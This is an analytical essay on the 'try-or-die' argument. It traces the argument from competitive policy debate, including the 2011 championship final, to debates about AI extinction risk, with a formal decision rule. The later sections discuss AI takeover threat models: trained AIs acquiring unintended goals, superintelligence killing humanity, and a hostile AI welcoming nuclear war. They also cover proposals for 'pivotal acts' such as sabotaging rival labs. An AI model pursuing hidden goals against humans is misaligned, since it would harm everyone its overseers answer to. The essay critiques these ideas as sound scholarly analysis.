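# The try-or-die argument: when a doomed status quo seems to justify any gamble

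## What the argument says and when it is valid

A try-or-die argument is a case for taking a dangerous step because the alternative is near-certain catastrophe. It has three lines:

1. If things go on as they are, catastrophe is almost certain.
2. The proposed plan has some chance of preventing it.
3. So the plan is worth adopting, whatever risks it carries.

The name comes from American competitive policy debate, where students argue before a judge about what the government should do, and the consequences they predict very often include human extinction. People also use the argument when debating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some who expect superintelligence to kill everyone use the argument to defend drastic steps to stop the technology. Others use it to defend building superintelligence soon, because they say everyone now alive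 will otherwise die of age or disease. Since people can use the argument for such opposed ends, its conclusion probably depends very little on its form and mostly on the probabilities that go into it.

### How debaters use the phrase

In a policy debate, two teams of two students compete. The affirmative proposes a plan, nearly always an action by the US federal government, and the negative argues against it. Judges vary in how they decide, but a popular approach is to vote for the plan if it does more good than harm. DebateUS's *Policy Debate Terminology* calls this approach "policy-making". *Impacts*, a coaching text from the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA), describes the judge as a decision-maker who weighs the plan against the status quo (what happens if nobody adopts the plan) and sometimes against another course of action.

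Suppose the affirmative wants the government to spend heavily on schools. *Solvency* is the proof that the plan would fix the problem, here poor education. A *disadvantage* is the negative's argument that the plan would set off a damaging chain of events, here that the spending would cause a recession and the recession would cause a war. The *impact* is the harm at the end of the chain, here the war. *Uniqueness* is the requirement that the harm happen only if the plan goes ahead. If the economy has already crashed, a crash is no reason to reject the plan, and debaters call the disadvantage non-unique. *Presumption* means that the negative wins if the affirmative fails to prove its case, because, according to the National Association for Urban Debate Leagues' *Glossary of Policy Debate Terms* (2019), change is riskier than leaving things alone.

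The reply that a disadvantage is non-unique is an inevitability claim, meaning a claim that a harm will happen whatever anyone decides and so cannot count against the plan. A try-or-die argument makes this claim about extinction, the largest harm there is. If extinction is coming anyway, a risk of extinction from the plan hardly counts against it. The presumption in favor of the status quo also loses its basis, because the status quo is no longer the safe choice.

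Neither glossary has an entry for "try or die", but judges use the phrase freely when explaining their votes. *Ballots From The Final Round Of The 2010 Tournament of Champions* (2010), from the debate coaching site The 3NR, collects three judges' reasons for their decisions in a high-school final. One of them, Brett Bricker, described the usual framing as "all of humanity will die, therefore we should try". The affirmative argued that economic growth and new technology would rescue the environment. The negative argued that growth was wrecking it and that only an economic collapse would stop the damage in time.

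Another of the judges, Michael Greenstein, explained that the label "try or die" applied to whichever side won the dispute over uniqueness. If growth was bound to end in collapse, it was try or die for the negative. If a turn away from growth was unsurvivable and technology still offered some hope, it was try or die for the affirmative. Greenstein concluded that abandoning growth would destroy the environment and voted affirmative, while conceding that devastating wars might follow. Bricker thought that the environment was already failing and that technology could not save it, so he voted negative, accepting war, poverty and a significant fall in population to avoid extinction. The affirmative won two votes to one. Both judges accepted gambling when doomed and disagreed only about which course was doomed. The college championship final a year later depended on much the same dispute.

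Debaters' habits push up their estimates of the chance of doom. CEDA explains that extinction became the standard impact because no harm is bigger. A team that claimed a lesser harm could lose on size alone, so teams learned to end every chain of events in extinction. A coach writing on The 3NR complained that the evidence almost never supports this. Most of the experts whom debaters quote write that an economic decline "could" or "may" lead to catastrophe, and the coach's rule of thumb was to treat such an impact as a one-in-four chance at best. If the plan has only a 50% chance of causing the decline, the risk is then one in eight, but a judge who assumed that the decline would cause extinction would put it at one in two.

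The same coach noted that when a team fails to answer an extinction claim, the judge treats the claim as conceded, the debate becomes "try or die" for the other side, and it no longer matters how much of its own case the silent team wins. CEDA explains that judges rarely accept anything as absolutely certain, but they take a concession as true. A missed reply can therefore make the judge treat a possible catastrophe as certain. Outside debate, a missed reply doesn't make a claim certain, so anyone using the argument there has to support the near-certainty with evidence.

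### The decision rule

Three probabilities are enough to state the argument exactly. The chance of doom, *t*, is the probability that the status quo ends in catastrophe. The chance of rescue, *r*, is the probability that the plan prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The plan's own risk, *d*, is the probability that the plan itself causes a catastrophe. Assume for now that only survival counts and that the risks are independent, so the plan is equally likely to backfire whether or not the world was heading for doom.

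Without the plan, the probability of survival is 1 − *t*. With the plan, survival depends first on the plan not causing a catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *d*. It also requires either that doom was not coming, which has probability 1 − *t*, or that doom was coming and the plan prevents it, which has probability *tr*. The probability of survival with the plan is therefore

(1 − *d*)(1 − *t* + *tr*).

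The plan is worth adopting when this is greater than 1 − *t*. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the risk that the plan may carry:

*d* < *tr* / (1 − *t* + *tr*).

The ceiling behaves oddly, as the table shows for a long shot that works 2% of the time and a better plan that works 20% of the time.

| Chance of doom (*t*) | Survival without the plan | Highest tolerable *d* if *r* = 2% | Highest tolerable *d* if *r* = 20% |
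|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 66% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 0% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

If doom is 50% likely, the long shot is acceptable only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is roughly no higher than its chance of preventing one. If doom is 99% likely, a plan with a 2% chance of preventing it is still barely acceptable even if the plan has a 66% chance of killing everyone by itself. If doom is certain, doing nothing offers no chance of survival, so the conclusion "whatever risks it carries" becomes literally true for any plan that is not itself certain to kill everyone.

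The highest tolerable odds that the plan causes a catastrophe equal *r* times the odds of doom. Raising the chance of doom from 50% to 59% raises the odds of doom from 1:1 to about 1.4:1. Raising it from 90% to 99%, also nine points, raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. The strength of a try-or-die argument therefore comes almost entirely from the last few percentage points of certainty, which are the hardest to justify, particularly when the forecast depends on a long chain of steps.

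Overestimating the chance of doom by those last few points can also do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of rescue and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of doom is 99%, the plan raises the probability of survival from 1% to about 1.5%. If the chance of doom is only 90%, the plan cuts the probability of survival from 10% to 5.9%. Because the possible loss is about eight times the possible gain, anyone who sees more than about an 11% chance that the 90% figure is correct should turn the plan down.

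An example in CEDA shows how much the case for a gamble depends on which event is uncertain. A plan has a 1% chance of preventing nuclear terrorism that would certainly cause extinction, but the plan would certainly bring about nuclear proliferation, which has a 1% chance of causing extinction. CEDA uses the example to contrast judges who put the size of a harm first with judges who put its probability first, but partway through, the 1% shifts from the chance that the plan works to the chance that the terrorism happens. If the terrorism is certain, then *t* is 100%, *r* is 1% and *d* is 1%, and the plan is an easy choice, with a 0.99% chance of survival against none. If the terrorism has a 1% chance of happening and the plan is sure to stop it, survival is 99% with or without the plan. In both cases the plan removes one percentage point of the risk from terrorism. The risk of a backfire lowers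 the chance of survival by only 0.01 points in the first case, because survival was unlikely anyway, but by a full point in the second, where survival was otherwise assured.

A try-or-die argument works only when the status quo leaves almost nothing to lose, and it weakens quickly as the chance of doom falls. Unlike Pascal's wager, it does not need an infinite reward. Pascal's wager holds that it is rational to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, and it applies equally well to someone whose life is going fine.

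### Sound uses

In some settings the reasoning is valid. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed one of them in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A gambler might have $500, need $1,000 by morning, and have no use for any smaller sum. The only bet available is on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38, or about 47% of the time. Betting $10 a spin gives the gambler about a 0.5% chance of reaching $1,000 before going broke, because the house has a small advantage on every dollar staked and the expected losses add up over hundreds of spins. Putting the whole $500 on a single spin gives a 47% chance. Dubins and Savage called this "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to hit the target if that is less, and they proved that no other strategy does better in an unfavourable game of this kind.

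In ice hockey's version of the argument, a team that trails by a goal near the end can replace its goaltender with an extra attacker, leaving its own net empty. Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown estimate in *Pulling the Goalie* (2018) that with both teams at full strength, each has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goaltender roughly triples the trailing team's chance, to about 2%, but raises the opponents' chance to about 4.3%, which makes them more than twice as likely to score next. The move is still worthwhile because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal behind should do it with around six minutes left, several minutes earlier than coaches usually did. It would be foolish in the first period, since a team one goal down then has plenty of ordinary ways to draw level.

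The gambler and the coach have advantages that people arguing about extinction usually lack. The gambler knows the odds of the wheel and the coach can see the score and the clock, so neither has to guess whether the status quo is losing. Each also has a fixed target, and falling far short of it is no worse than just missing it. The gambler is also risking his own money rather than other people's.

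### What is missing from the rule

The rule compares the plan only with the status quo, which makes it easy to overlook a third option, such as waiting or a safer plan. In debate, the negative can offer a third option as a counterplan, which the National Association for Urban Debate Leagues defines as a solution superior to both the plan and the status quo. The coach on The 3NR thought that teams should do so more often. Even a poor third option greatly lowers the risk that the plan may carry. With a 99% chance of doom and a 2% chance of rescue, that risk can be as high as 66%, but an alternative with a 2% chance of survival lowers the limit to 33%. When doom under the status quo is certain, an alternative with a 1% chance of survival lowers the limit from 100% to 50%. "We are doomed if we do nothing" is therefore a much weaker premise than "we are doomed unless we do this", and a speaker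 can easily slip from one to the other.

The rule also leaves out when doom arrives. CEDA advises debaters to prioritize the nearer of two harms, because a harm due in 2100 leaves decades to find another remedy. Delay is valuable even if no remedy ever appears. Suppose a person is certain to die in 30 years, and a treatment available today has a 2% chance of adding another 50. Under the rule, with *t* at 100%, any risk below 100% is acceptable. But the treatment adds only one year of life on average, and a backfire today would forfeit 30. Judged by expected years of life instead of bare survival, the highest acceptable risk is about 3%. Waiting may also bring better information about the danger and the cure.

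The argument also assumes that only survival counts. In the 2010 ballots on The 3NR, Bricker found it hard to tell whether a very large war that stopped short of extinction counted in the affirmative's "try or die" calculation. A rule with only two outcomes, survival and catastrophe, leaves out such a war, as well as any outcome worse than the doom the gamble is meant to avert. A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably refuse a treatment that offers a slim chance of a cure and a large chance of a more painful death. The comparable case for humanity would be a plan that risked lasting misery to avoid extinction.

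Finally, the person who decides to gamble may not be the one who bears the loss. The standard example is an insolvent bank that takes large risks to survive, which economists call "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth only $90 million. If it closes today, the depositors recover $90 million and the shareholders get nothing. The managers then find an investment that has a 10% chance of turning those assets into $150 million and a 90% chance of shrinking them to $60 million. This is a bad investment, because it would leave the bank with $69 million on average. But the shareholders are in a try-or-die position. They have nothing to lose, and a 10% chance of $50 million is worth $5 million to them. The depositors, or the taxpayers who guarantee their deposits, can expect to be $26 million worse off than if the bank closed today.

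## A championship debate decided on try or die

The final of the 2011 National Debate Tournament, the US college championship in policy debate, took place in Dallas that March. *NU debate wins 14th national championship* (The Daily Northwestern, 2011) reports that Matt Fisher and Stephanie Spies of Northwestern University, who had lost the previous year's final, argued the affirmative. Ovais Inamullah and Stephen Weil of Emory University argued the negative. The season's topic, according to the tournament's results page (National Debate Tournament, 2011), was whether the federal government should issue more of certain visas or let more people qualify for them. By the end of the final, visas hardly mattered, and the judges were deciding whether it would be better for the world economy to collapse. Northwestern argued that it would not, and the judges voted 4–1 in its favor.

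### Emory's case for collapse

Emory argued for "dedevelopment", or "dedev", which means ending economic growth. Emory said that growth would eventually collapse whatever anyone did, and that if it continued until then, global warming would kill everyone. A collapse now, Emory argued, would cut emissions in time to prevent this, and although it might also start wars, people could survive them.

This was a try-or-die argument from the negative. Emory gave up the presumption that usually favors the negative and asked the judges to accept an enormous change. In the decision rule, the chance of doom is the probability that continued growth ends in extinction, the chance of rescue is the probability that a collapse prevents extinction, and the plan's own risk is the probability that the collapse causes a catastrophic war.

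Emory switched to this argument partway through the debate, so both teams had little time to develop their positions. Northwestern never answered several of the points that decided the dissenting vote.

### Aaron Hardy's dissent

Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2011* (2011) collects the judges' explanations. Aaron Hardy of Whitman College, the only judge to vote for Emory, called his decision "a pretty classic 'try or die' vote".

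Hardy began with warming. Emory had questioned each catastrophe Northwestern predicted, but Northwestern never argued that anyone would survive unchecked warming. In its first speech, Northwestern had quoted a writer who linked the loss of the Amazon to extinction through climate change. Hardy therefore took it as agreed that warming would kill everyone, and asked only whether growth or collapse was more likely to stop it.

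He thought growth had almost no chance. Northwestern relied on the environmental Kuznets curve, the theory that pollution rises as a country develops and then falls once the country is rich. Emory replied that rich countries look cleaner because they shift their pollution to poorer ones, and Northwestern did not respond.

Hardy then decided that growth was bound to collapse. Emory had given three reasons: complex societies become too hard to sustain, growth destroys the environment it depends on, and the earth's resources are finite. He thought Northwestern had answered the first well, but he found no answer to the third. He considered counting a line about "ways to cope" in one of Northwestern's sources as an answer, but decided it was too vague and might not be about resources.

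Northwestern's main objection was that a collapse would cause wars, but if collapse was inevitable, those wars would come anyway and could not count against having it now. Hardy asked, "If growth will collapse no matter what, why not collapse now", since an immediate collapse had at least some chance of stopping warming.

The last step was to show that collapse had such a chance. Hardy doubted that people would emerge from it with gentler, greener values. But he found Emory's evidence that a ruined economy would emit much less carbon "quite good", and Northwestern's main reply addressed only a small recession. He wrote that the survivors might live in something like *Mad Max*, but they would not emit enough to cause extinction.

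Hardy concluded that it made little difference whether the risk on Northwestern's side was 10% or 40%, since neither was enough to overcome "try or die". He said an argument that warming would not kill everyone would have altered the debate significantly and could have changed his vote. His vote could also have changed if a catastrophe from collapse had seemed much likelier and faster. He thought Northwestern could still have won by saying that its wars would come first and "you only die once", but Emory had made those wars seem too unlikely.

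### Where the reasoning depends on certainty

Hardy's indifference between a 10% and a 40% risk makes sense only if doom is very likely or the rescue very promising. Suppose a collapse has a 10% chance of preventing extinction from warming. Under the decision rule, a 10% risk of causing extinction by war is acceptable once the chance of doom passes 53%, but a 40% risk is acceptable only above 87%. If the collapse has a 50% chance of working, the thresholds fall to 18% and 57%. When the chance of doom is between the two thresholds, a judge following the rule would accept a 10% risk but reject a 40% one.

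The argument is just as sensitive to the claim that collapse is inevitable. Suppose that a collapse, whenever it comes, has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophic war, and that continued growth has a 70% chance of ending in collapse. Collapsing now then carries a 40% risk of such a war, 12 percentage points more than the 28% risk from continued growth. The gap disappears only if the later collapse is certain.

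Even if the collapse were certain, its timing would matter. Emory's two predictions fit together only if growth would end too late to prevent extinction from warming. If resources ran out soon enough, emissions would fall without anyone choosing to wreck the economy. A later collapse would also give people more years of ordinary life and more time to look for a remedy. Hardy noted that Northwestern had not tried to show that a collapse now would be worse than one later.

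### Why two of the other judges disagreed

Kevin Kallmyer of the University of Mary Washington agreed with Hardy that a collapse was unlikely to cause a war, but still voted for Northwestern. Kallmyer expected a collapse to make warming worse, because people would turn to cheaper and dirtier fuels, while growth would make a worldwide shift to green energy more likely. Emory had described a desirable end state without explaining how to reach it, in particular what would shut down polluting industries immediately.

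Kallmyer also rejected the inevitability claim. Emory had said that complexity made growth unsustainable, and Northwestern had said that societies could solve the problems complexity created. Kallmyer thought neither team had settled the matter, and he was "not certain enough that collapse is inevitable to risk humanity in the short-term". Hardy was certain because of a different point, the unanswered one about resources.

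Sarah Topp of Trinity University was more worried about war. Topp accepted that wrecking the economy might reduce emissions, but called it a fantasy to think that people living through a collapse would put the environment first. Countries short of energy and other necessities would probably fight over them. Topp considered a war between the United States and China possible but unlikely as things stood, and thought a collapse would make it probable. In its last speech, Emory had not disputed that such a war would turn nuclear. Topp concluded that it was "safer to delay war than it is to collapse the economy". Topp therefore counted delay as a gain, whereas Hardy gave it no weight once he believed the collapse was certain.

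Topp framed the environmental question as "Should we rely on tech fixes or crash?" That wording leaves out other options, such as a carbon tax that reduces emissions while the economy keeps running. A judge could share all of Emory's fears about warming and still prefer one of these options to a collapse.

### How an unanswered claim becomes a certainty

Hardy called dedevelopment "ultimately a pretty silly argument" and thought Northwestern's evidence would have beaten the evidence teams usually read for it. He still voted for dedevelopment because of the rule on unanswered claims, which some leagues apply more strictly than others.

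Christian Communicators of America's *Policy Debate FAQ* (2018), a guide for judges in a small league, applies the rule even when the judge knows the claim is false. The judge may point out the mistake on the ballot but may not let it affect the result. The *General Debate Judge Guide* also tells judges to treat an argument as valid if the other team dropped it or responded poorly. Judges track the arguments on a flowsheet, a page with a column for each speech. According to *flowsheet logic and notecard logic*, a former debater's post on the forum LessWrong, an argument that reaches the last column without a reply will typically win the round. Pointing out its logical fallacies may not count as a reply unless the debater also quotes a published source.

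Under the rule, judges in the 2011 final had to treat it as certain that warming would kill everyone and that growth would run out of resources. That left them almost no reason to count against a collapse. It did not show that experts were certain of either claim. Hardy listed replies that Northwestern could have made about resources, including unlimited recycling and expansion into space, but he could not make them on its behalf.

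The practice has defenders. Christian Communicators of America describes debate as training in argument, with no policy to enact. If judges rewarded the best policy, the affirmative would automatically win every round once debaters had found that policy. Judges are also more easily persuaded by what they already believe. A judge who favors small government will find a case for central control weak however well a student makes it. A commenter on The 3NR's *The Layne Kirshon Hypothetical* (2009) applied the principle to a case in which one team had failed to dispute that nuclear war was desirable. The commenter would have voted for the other team, because a judge who rejected the claim would have to bring in arguments that nobody had made.

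This is a good defense of the rule as a way of judging students, but it gives no support to the premises.

Some people within debate want judges to be less deferential. In the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* (2026), Bryce Piotrowski, who runs a school debate program, criticizes deferential judging in Public Forum, another high-school format. Piotrowski writes that many judges there would hear the right "magic words" and grant "100% strength of link to extinction" until the other team objected. Piotrowski would have judges ignore any argument they cannot explain back to the debaters without adding their own reasoning. That would rule out bare assertions of doom, but it probably would not have changed Hardy's vote, since Emory had given reasons and quoted several writers in support.

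Ethos Debate, a coaching site, suggests that teams ask the judge to treat absurd catastrophes as having zero probability. It argues that calling extinction "very, very unlikely" does not help when even a 0.01% chance of it outweighs everything else. But the site admits that the line between absurd and merely unlikely is blurry, and that zero can be as unjustified as 100%. NCFCA, another league, more modestly tells its judges not to expect an answer to every argument, so a team can leave a minor point unanswered without necessarily losing the debate. This would not have saved Northwestern either, because the claim that warming would kill everyone was a major one.

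### Long chains of events

The coach who proposed treating extinction claims as one-in-four chances at best was writing on The 3NR only weeks before the final. He was probably Scott Phillips, who wrote for the site, since commenters on the post thank "Scott". If the one-in-four figure replaces Hardy's certainty about warming, his conclusion no longer holds. If the wars counted against it, even a collapse that was sure to stop warming would be acceptable only with a 25% or lower risk of causing extinction by war.

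Phillips wanted debaters to spend less time on the final catastrophe and more on the steps leading to it, because attacking an early step weakens the case for every catastrophe that depends on it. One commenter added that if a team argues only that the environment is resilient, it may make extinction seem more likely, because it appears to concede all the earlier steps.

David Berube's essay *Debunking Mini-Max Reasoning*, in *Perspectives in Controversy*, edited by Kenneth Broda-Bahm, took up the same weakness. It criticizes the long causal chains that debaters use to connect ordinary policies with unlikely but enormous harms. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, a five-step chain has about a 33% chance of happening and a ten-step chain about 11%. For a ten-step chain to be 90% likely, each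 step has to be about 99% likely. Every step can therefore be plausible while the whole chain is far from the near-certainty that a try-or-die argument needs.

The next year's championship final was partly about such chains. Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012) records a 3–2 win for Georgetown, which argued that the world is too complex for predictions in which one event simply triggers the next. Ryan Galloway, who voted for Georgetown, found it a close question whether a 1% risk justified acting. Jarrod Atchison, who also voted for Georgetown, accepted that better predictions offered the best chance of avoiding extinction. He labeled this point "try or die", so an attack on one kind of doom forecast had itself become a try-or-die argument.

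### Does extinction outweigh everything?

A commenter on the 3NR post objected that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". The phrase comes from Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear weapons that debaters have quoted for decades. Schell argued that extinction is unlike other losses because it destroys every future generation as well as the living. He reasoned that even a small chance of an infinite loss is an infinite loss, so people should treat the possibility of extinction as morally equivalent to its certainty.

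David Cheshier, then director of debate at Georgia State University, explains the limits of this argument in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?* Almost any act might change the risk of nuclear war by a tiny amount, so if every such risk were infinite, a person could not decide which shoe to put on first. The argument also makes a 1% chance of nuclear war as bad as a 99% chance, though anyone would prefer the 1% chance. It therefore could not have settled the 2011 final, where each team said the other's course led to extinction. Hardy wrote that relative probabilities mattered more than the size of the harms.

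Schell's argument does not favor desperate gambles either. He wrote that "we have no right to gamble" with extinction, because nobody gets another chance after losing. His position is closer to Northwestern's warning that you only die once than to Emory's case for collapse. Cheshier points out that Schell also denied that preventing extinction justifies every action, and held that people must still treat one another decently.

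Cheshier contrasts Schell with Daniel Callahan, whose *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973) warned that governments use threats to survival to excuse terrible acts. Callahan's examples included the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and the Nazis' appeal to the survival of the "Aryan race". He still thought survival was a serious concern, and Cheshier notes that nuclear war would destroy people's rights along with everything else. Callahan advised first finding out which threats are real and which are imaginary. Hardy could not do that for warming, because the rules allowed him to consider only what the two teams had said about it.

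## Desperate plans when AI catastrophe is taken as certain

Hardy treated doom as certain because the rules of debate required it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), became nearly certain of it after working on the danger for two decades. On April 1, 2022, he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI want what its makers intend, and he put the chance of survival at about 0%. He spent much of the post arguing against the try-or-die conclusion that any scheme was now worth a gamble.

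The post's April 1 date left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls it "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. But Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recalls hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to their logarithm. Raising the probability of survival from 50% to 67% adds about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% also adds about one bit, although the probability rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ten bits would take humanity from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky chose this measure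 because people lose heart when nothing they do visibly changes the outcome, and in log odds their small contributions still count and add up.

The measure doesn't rule out gambling, since a reckless plan that raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 1.5% still gains more than half a bit. Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put into such a calculation. He thinks people overstate the chance of rescue and ignore much of the harm.

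### Why Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes

Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever but doubtful plan asking why they shouldn't act as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't. He answered that in the worlds where humanity survives, people kept an accurate picture of a terrible situation until something went unexpectedly right, and they had the resources and judgment to use it. Someone who has staked everything on one unlikely plan is badly placed to use a different opportunity.

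This amounts to a third option, staying ready for luck, and even a slim chance of luck limits how much risk is justified in a gamble. But nobody has observed a surviving world, so Yudkowsky was judging what is likely. His judgment is less convincing where luck would be useless without years of committed preparation. Ladish allows for this, and thinks it is legitimate to work on one thing that any successful plan would need, even if the other requirements will probably never all be met.

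Yudkowsky also warned that people rarely stop at one improbable assumption. He wrote that even if it could be rational to stake everything on one unlikely premise, a person could do so only once in a lifetime. Suppose a plan works only if rival companies slow down, governments cooperate and a new training method succeeds. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the plan has a 0.1% chance. The chance would be higher if these conditions tended to occur together. For instance, a frightening accident might persuade both companies and governments to be careful.

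Yudkowsky thinks a plan's stated chance of success is probably too high. He gave about a 50% chance to a scheme that looked certain to work even to him, and no chance to one that looked 40% likely to work. He compared AI to rocketry and computer security, where untested designs usually fail, and noted that nobody can fully test a superintelligence before facing it. A steep discount seems reasonable, but he offered no data to show that 40% should become 0% rather than, say, 5%. That difference greatly changes how much risk is acceptable under the decision rule. If doom is 95% likely, a plan with a 40% chance of rescue can carry up to an 88% risk of its own. The limit falls to 49% if the chance of rescue is 5%, and to zero if there is no chance of rescue.

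Yudkowsky's last objection was that desperate schemes usually do harm. People who answer every criticism with "we're all doomed anyway" never fix the flaws critics find. Their schemes also take money and talent from work that might leave humanity better prepared for good luck. He gave no examples, but the mechanism is plausible, and Hardy's ballot shows a version of it. Once Hardy believed that growth was bound to collapse, he no longer counted the wars a collapse might cause.

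Yudkowsky said the same about lying and breaking moral rules for the cause. He argued that lies would destroy the trust people would need to cooperate if hope appeared, and wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." That position is easy to hold about plans that are sure to fail, and he conceded that there might be an argument for breaking the rules if doing so would really save the world.

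Commenters on the post discussed whether public warnings about AI might speed up its development more than they made it safe. One asked why that would matter if the warnings merely accelerated doom: "weren't we still doomed?" Another replied that this was unclear, because the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy put her chance of success at 30%, and faster development would leave her less time. The questioner's point depends on doom being certain, and even if it were, an earlier doom would take years off everyone's life.

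### Outs and luck

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player's outs are the cards they could still draw that might let them win. Playing to your outs means planning as though you will draw one, even if you probably won't, because playing safely would only delay the loss.

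A *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck. Ladish admitted that nobody has such a list for AI, so playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He also said that the phrase didn't justify crazy or violent plans, since most of those would fail. A commenter pointed out that one of the outs may be that the position is better than it looks. If there is a 5% chance that the forecast of doom is wrong and a 2% chance that a reckless plan would work, someone who sacrifices everything for the plan gives up the larger chance for the smaller one.

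Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the situation was quite likely better than it looked. In *Success without dignity*, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In his view, training might give roughly human-level AIs the aims that people intend. Those AIs could then do safety research, watch for dangerous systems and greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. He considered several arguments for doom, including that AI might pass human level too quickly for this to work, and found each plausible but less than 50% likely.

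He admitted that many people would find his picture vague and wishful. But it can weaken a try-or-die argument without being very likely. If doom is 99% likely, a plan with a 10% chance of rescue is worth trying even with a risk of up to about 91% that it causes catastrophe itself. If doom is 90% likely, that limit falls to about 47%.

### Pivotal acts

A desperate plan can do damage before anyone carries it out. One such plan is a *pivotal act*, a single act large enough to turn humanity off a dangerous path. In the usual example, the first company to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) uses it to shut down every rival project. The company might hack its rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips or threaten them. The argument is that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that one of the rivals will eventually build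 one if the first company lets them continue.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepts both of these claims but denies that the company has to act alone. He argues that well before the company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

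Critch also expects the plan to do harm before it is carried out. A company that plans to attack its rivals will attract staff who distrust outsiders and, later, each other. If it gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and safety, and will race harder. The decision rule leaves this out because it treats the chance of doom as fixed, when planning the attack makes doom more likely.

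Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to build them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the work across many people and institutions. This would be harder to coordinate but involve less extreme risks.

One commenter replied that people turn to pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or anyone else, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suspected that supporters already thought a pivotal act was unlikely to succeed, but thought regulation was even less likely to work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether governments will listen in time.

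### The TIME article

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. Participating countries should be ready to use an airstrike to destroy a cluster built by a country outside the agreement. He wrote that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs, and that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

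Two days later Yudkowsky complained people were misreading this as a call for nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should bomb the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought unclear warnings had helped start both world wars.

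The article can be reconciled with "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote openly that he expected governments to reject the plan and everyone to die. He also distinguished lawful force under a treaty from private violence, and stated the possible loss of life so that opponents could argue that it was too great.

Even if governments adopted the ban, inspectors would have to find hidden clusters, the ban would have to hold as training became more efficient, and researchers would have to use the time to solve alignment. If each step had a 46% chance given the ones before it, the ban would have about a 10% chance of averting doom. Under the decision rule, such a ban may carry a risk of catastrophe of up to about 66% if doom is otherwise 95% likely, but only 2.4% if doom is 20% likely. A ban with a 5% chance of starting a catastrophic nuclear war would be easily justified in the first case but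 carry about twice the acceptable risk in the second. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All*, LessWrong's discussion of the article, made the same point without the formula, saying that nearly everyone would call the proposals "deranged" at a 1% risk from AI, and that everyone would join the fight against AI at 50% or more.

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* objects that the plan leaves out the best alternatives. Governments worried enough to risk nuclear war over AI could also spend billions or even trillions of dollars on alignment research, and would have many peaceful ways to deal with a country that refused to cooperate. These options are barely available while governments are unconcerned, but the same is true of the ban. The essay adds that a hostile AI might want a nuclear war if it could survive one.

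### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards an AI's behavior without determining its goals. In an example from the book's online material, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may be aiming for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, since any of these would get the barn painted. A far more intelligent AI would pursue such goals by means nobody intended, and humans would be in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide ban backed by force.

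A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog summed up this strategy as "ban or bust" and complained that it makes everything else look futile. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70%).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting the AIs down (60%).
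- The AIs prove unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives a 2.6% chance of doom. He called even that risk "totally fucking insane" and wanted the world to do far more about it.

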